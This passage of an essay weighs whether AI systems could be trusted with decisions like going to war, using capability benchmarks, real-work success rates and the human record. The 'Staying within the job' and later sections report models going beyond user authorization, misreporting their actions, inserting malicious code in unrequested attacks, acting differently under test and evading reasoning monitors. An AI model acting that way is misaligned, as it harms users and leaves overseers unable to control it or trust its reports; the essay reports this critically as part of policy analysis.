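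An official who got one decision in five wrong would soon be removed. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. As an illustration, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about half a minute if its curve kept its shape that far out, but it may not. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a human half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, though it would hardly affect the estimate of how fast they are growing.

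AI capabilities are growing very fast, according to METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). But the update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on those. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Deciding whether to start a war is more like scoring an argument than fixing a program, since no automatic check can show that the answer was right.

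Results from real work are also lower than the horizons suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October the company's agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six leading models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

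An average can also hide inconsistency. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, correctly answered 62.5% of the questions on all five attempts in a test on real spreadsheets and reports. The model therefore got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once.

Success rates doubled in seven months, so an argument based on today's failures may soon be out of date. But even a system that never failed at spreadsheet tasks would not have been tested on decisions about whether to go to war.

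### Staying within the job

A decision-maker must also respect the limits of its authority. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorized without checking back, and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model used external tools when this was unsafe.

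The same model had become better at completing complex tasks, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. This makes a track record harder to rely on, because a new version can be more capable than the old one and still be worse at staying within its limits. A court that updated its sentencing program would have to build a new track record, at least for the failures that the update might have introduced.

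Supporters of the reliability view can fairly call this a success for testing, since OpenAI found the problem before release and released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But tests are much better at finding common failures than rare ones. A failure that happens in one run in ten will almost certainly appear in 100 runs, while one that happens in one run in 100,000 has only a 0.1% chance of appearing.

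Some failures are common enough to find easily. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, inserting malicious code into software that other people use, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Systems may behave differently when they recognize a test, so good or bad results may not carry over to real use.

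### The human record

None of this shows that humans make such decisions reliably, because no human has a track record in them either. No president has had to decide whether to answer a large nuclear attack. Most leaders take office without having started or avoided a war, and leave after making too few such decisions for anyone to calculate a failure rate.

The long nuclear peace doesn't show that the risk of nuclear war is low. People often assume that if nuclear war were all that likely, it would have happened by now, which is what the computer security expert Geer (2015) imagines a member of the public saying about a digital Pearl Harbor. The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons since 1949 without using them on each other. If each of those 77 years counts as an independent trial, the rule of three puts the yearly risk below about 4%. At 4%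 a year, a nuclear war within the next century would be almost certain. The true risk may be far lower, but 77 years are too few to show that, and they include near misses like Petrov's. The record is also biased toward peace, because fewer people would be alive to observe it after a nuclear war.

Humans have a longer and much worse record with constitutions. No regulator would license a program that, in testing, made the decision President Hindenburg of Germany made in February 1933. He signed an emergency decree suspending civil liberties, and it remained in force until the Nazi regime fell twelve years later.

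Anyone who says that a machine must not decide on war because nobody has proved it reliable should explain why the same rule doesn't disqualify the president, whose reliability is also unproven. One explanation is that voters chose the president, but that has little to do with reliability. The lack of proof for both doesn't show that a machine would decide as well as a president, because their unknown failure rates may differ. It also doesn't satisfy the reliability view's condition that a machine must be shown to decide better before it takes over. If no decision-maker, human or machine, can meet that condition, the view doesn't tell us whom to choose.

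### More varied errors

People who prefer humans in these cases often say that human errors are more varied. That is a good reason to prefer a thousand judges to one program, but a much weaker reason to prefer one president, who is also a single decision-maker and whose advisers may hesitate to contradict him.

Requiring several deciders to agree makes wrongful action less likely if they make different mistakes. Suppose a president would order an attack in 5% of the cases where it would be wrong, and a program would recommend one in 1% of them. If their errors are independent and both must agree, a wrongful attack happens in only one of every 2,000 such cases. But if they miss cases where force is needed at the same rates, the country will fail to act in about 6% of those cases. Requiring agreement is still worthwhile when acting wrongly is irreversible and a mistaken refusal can be corrected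 the next day, but not when waiting is just as deadly. It also gives the program a veto, so the president no longer has final authority to attack.

### Motives we understand

Some also argue that we understand human motives better than AI motives. We have much experience with what fear, ambition and love of one's children make people do, so we can make some guess about how a president would behave in an unprecedented crisis. In statistical terms, this is prior knowledge that partly makes up for the lack of trials.

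People can badly misjudge whether a leader is reliable. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on once he had given his word. Engineers can test an AI system in ways that nobody can test a president, such as by putting a thousand copies through slightly different versions of the same crisis.

But nobody yet has much idea what a language model would do in a situation unlike any in its training. One way to find out is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. But according to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this monitoring in some tests. For now, this uncertainty gives humans a real advantage, though better methods of studying AI could reduce that advantage.

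### Delay and reversal

A more practical reply is to make decisions easier to reverse, whoever takes them. A decision-maker whose mistakes last only a day doesn't need to be nearly as reliable as one whose mistakes last forever, and each reversal adds to the decision-maker's track record.

South Korea's constitution lets parliament reverse a declaration of martial law. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it on the night of 3 December 2024, some lawmakers climbed fences to get into the parliament building, and within about three hours they had voted to end it. The same rule could have stopped a program that declared martial law. But it worked only because the lawmakers could reach the chamber and the president's troops didn't keep them out. If the program had also controlled the troops and the doors, parliament's right to reverse its decision might have been worthless.

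Delay can also be dangerous. A government that waits a week before answering an invasion may lose the country, and a president who hears that missiles are on the way may have only minutes to decide. Planners can make such cases rarer, though. A country whose only missiles sit in silos has a reason to launch them before the reported attack arrives. A country that keeps some of its missiles on submarines can wait to see whether the report is true, because the submarines would survive the attack.
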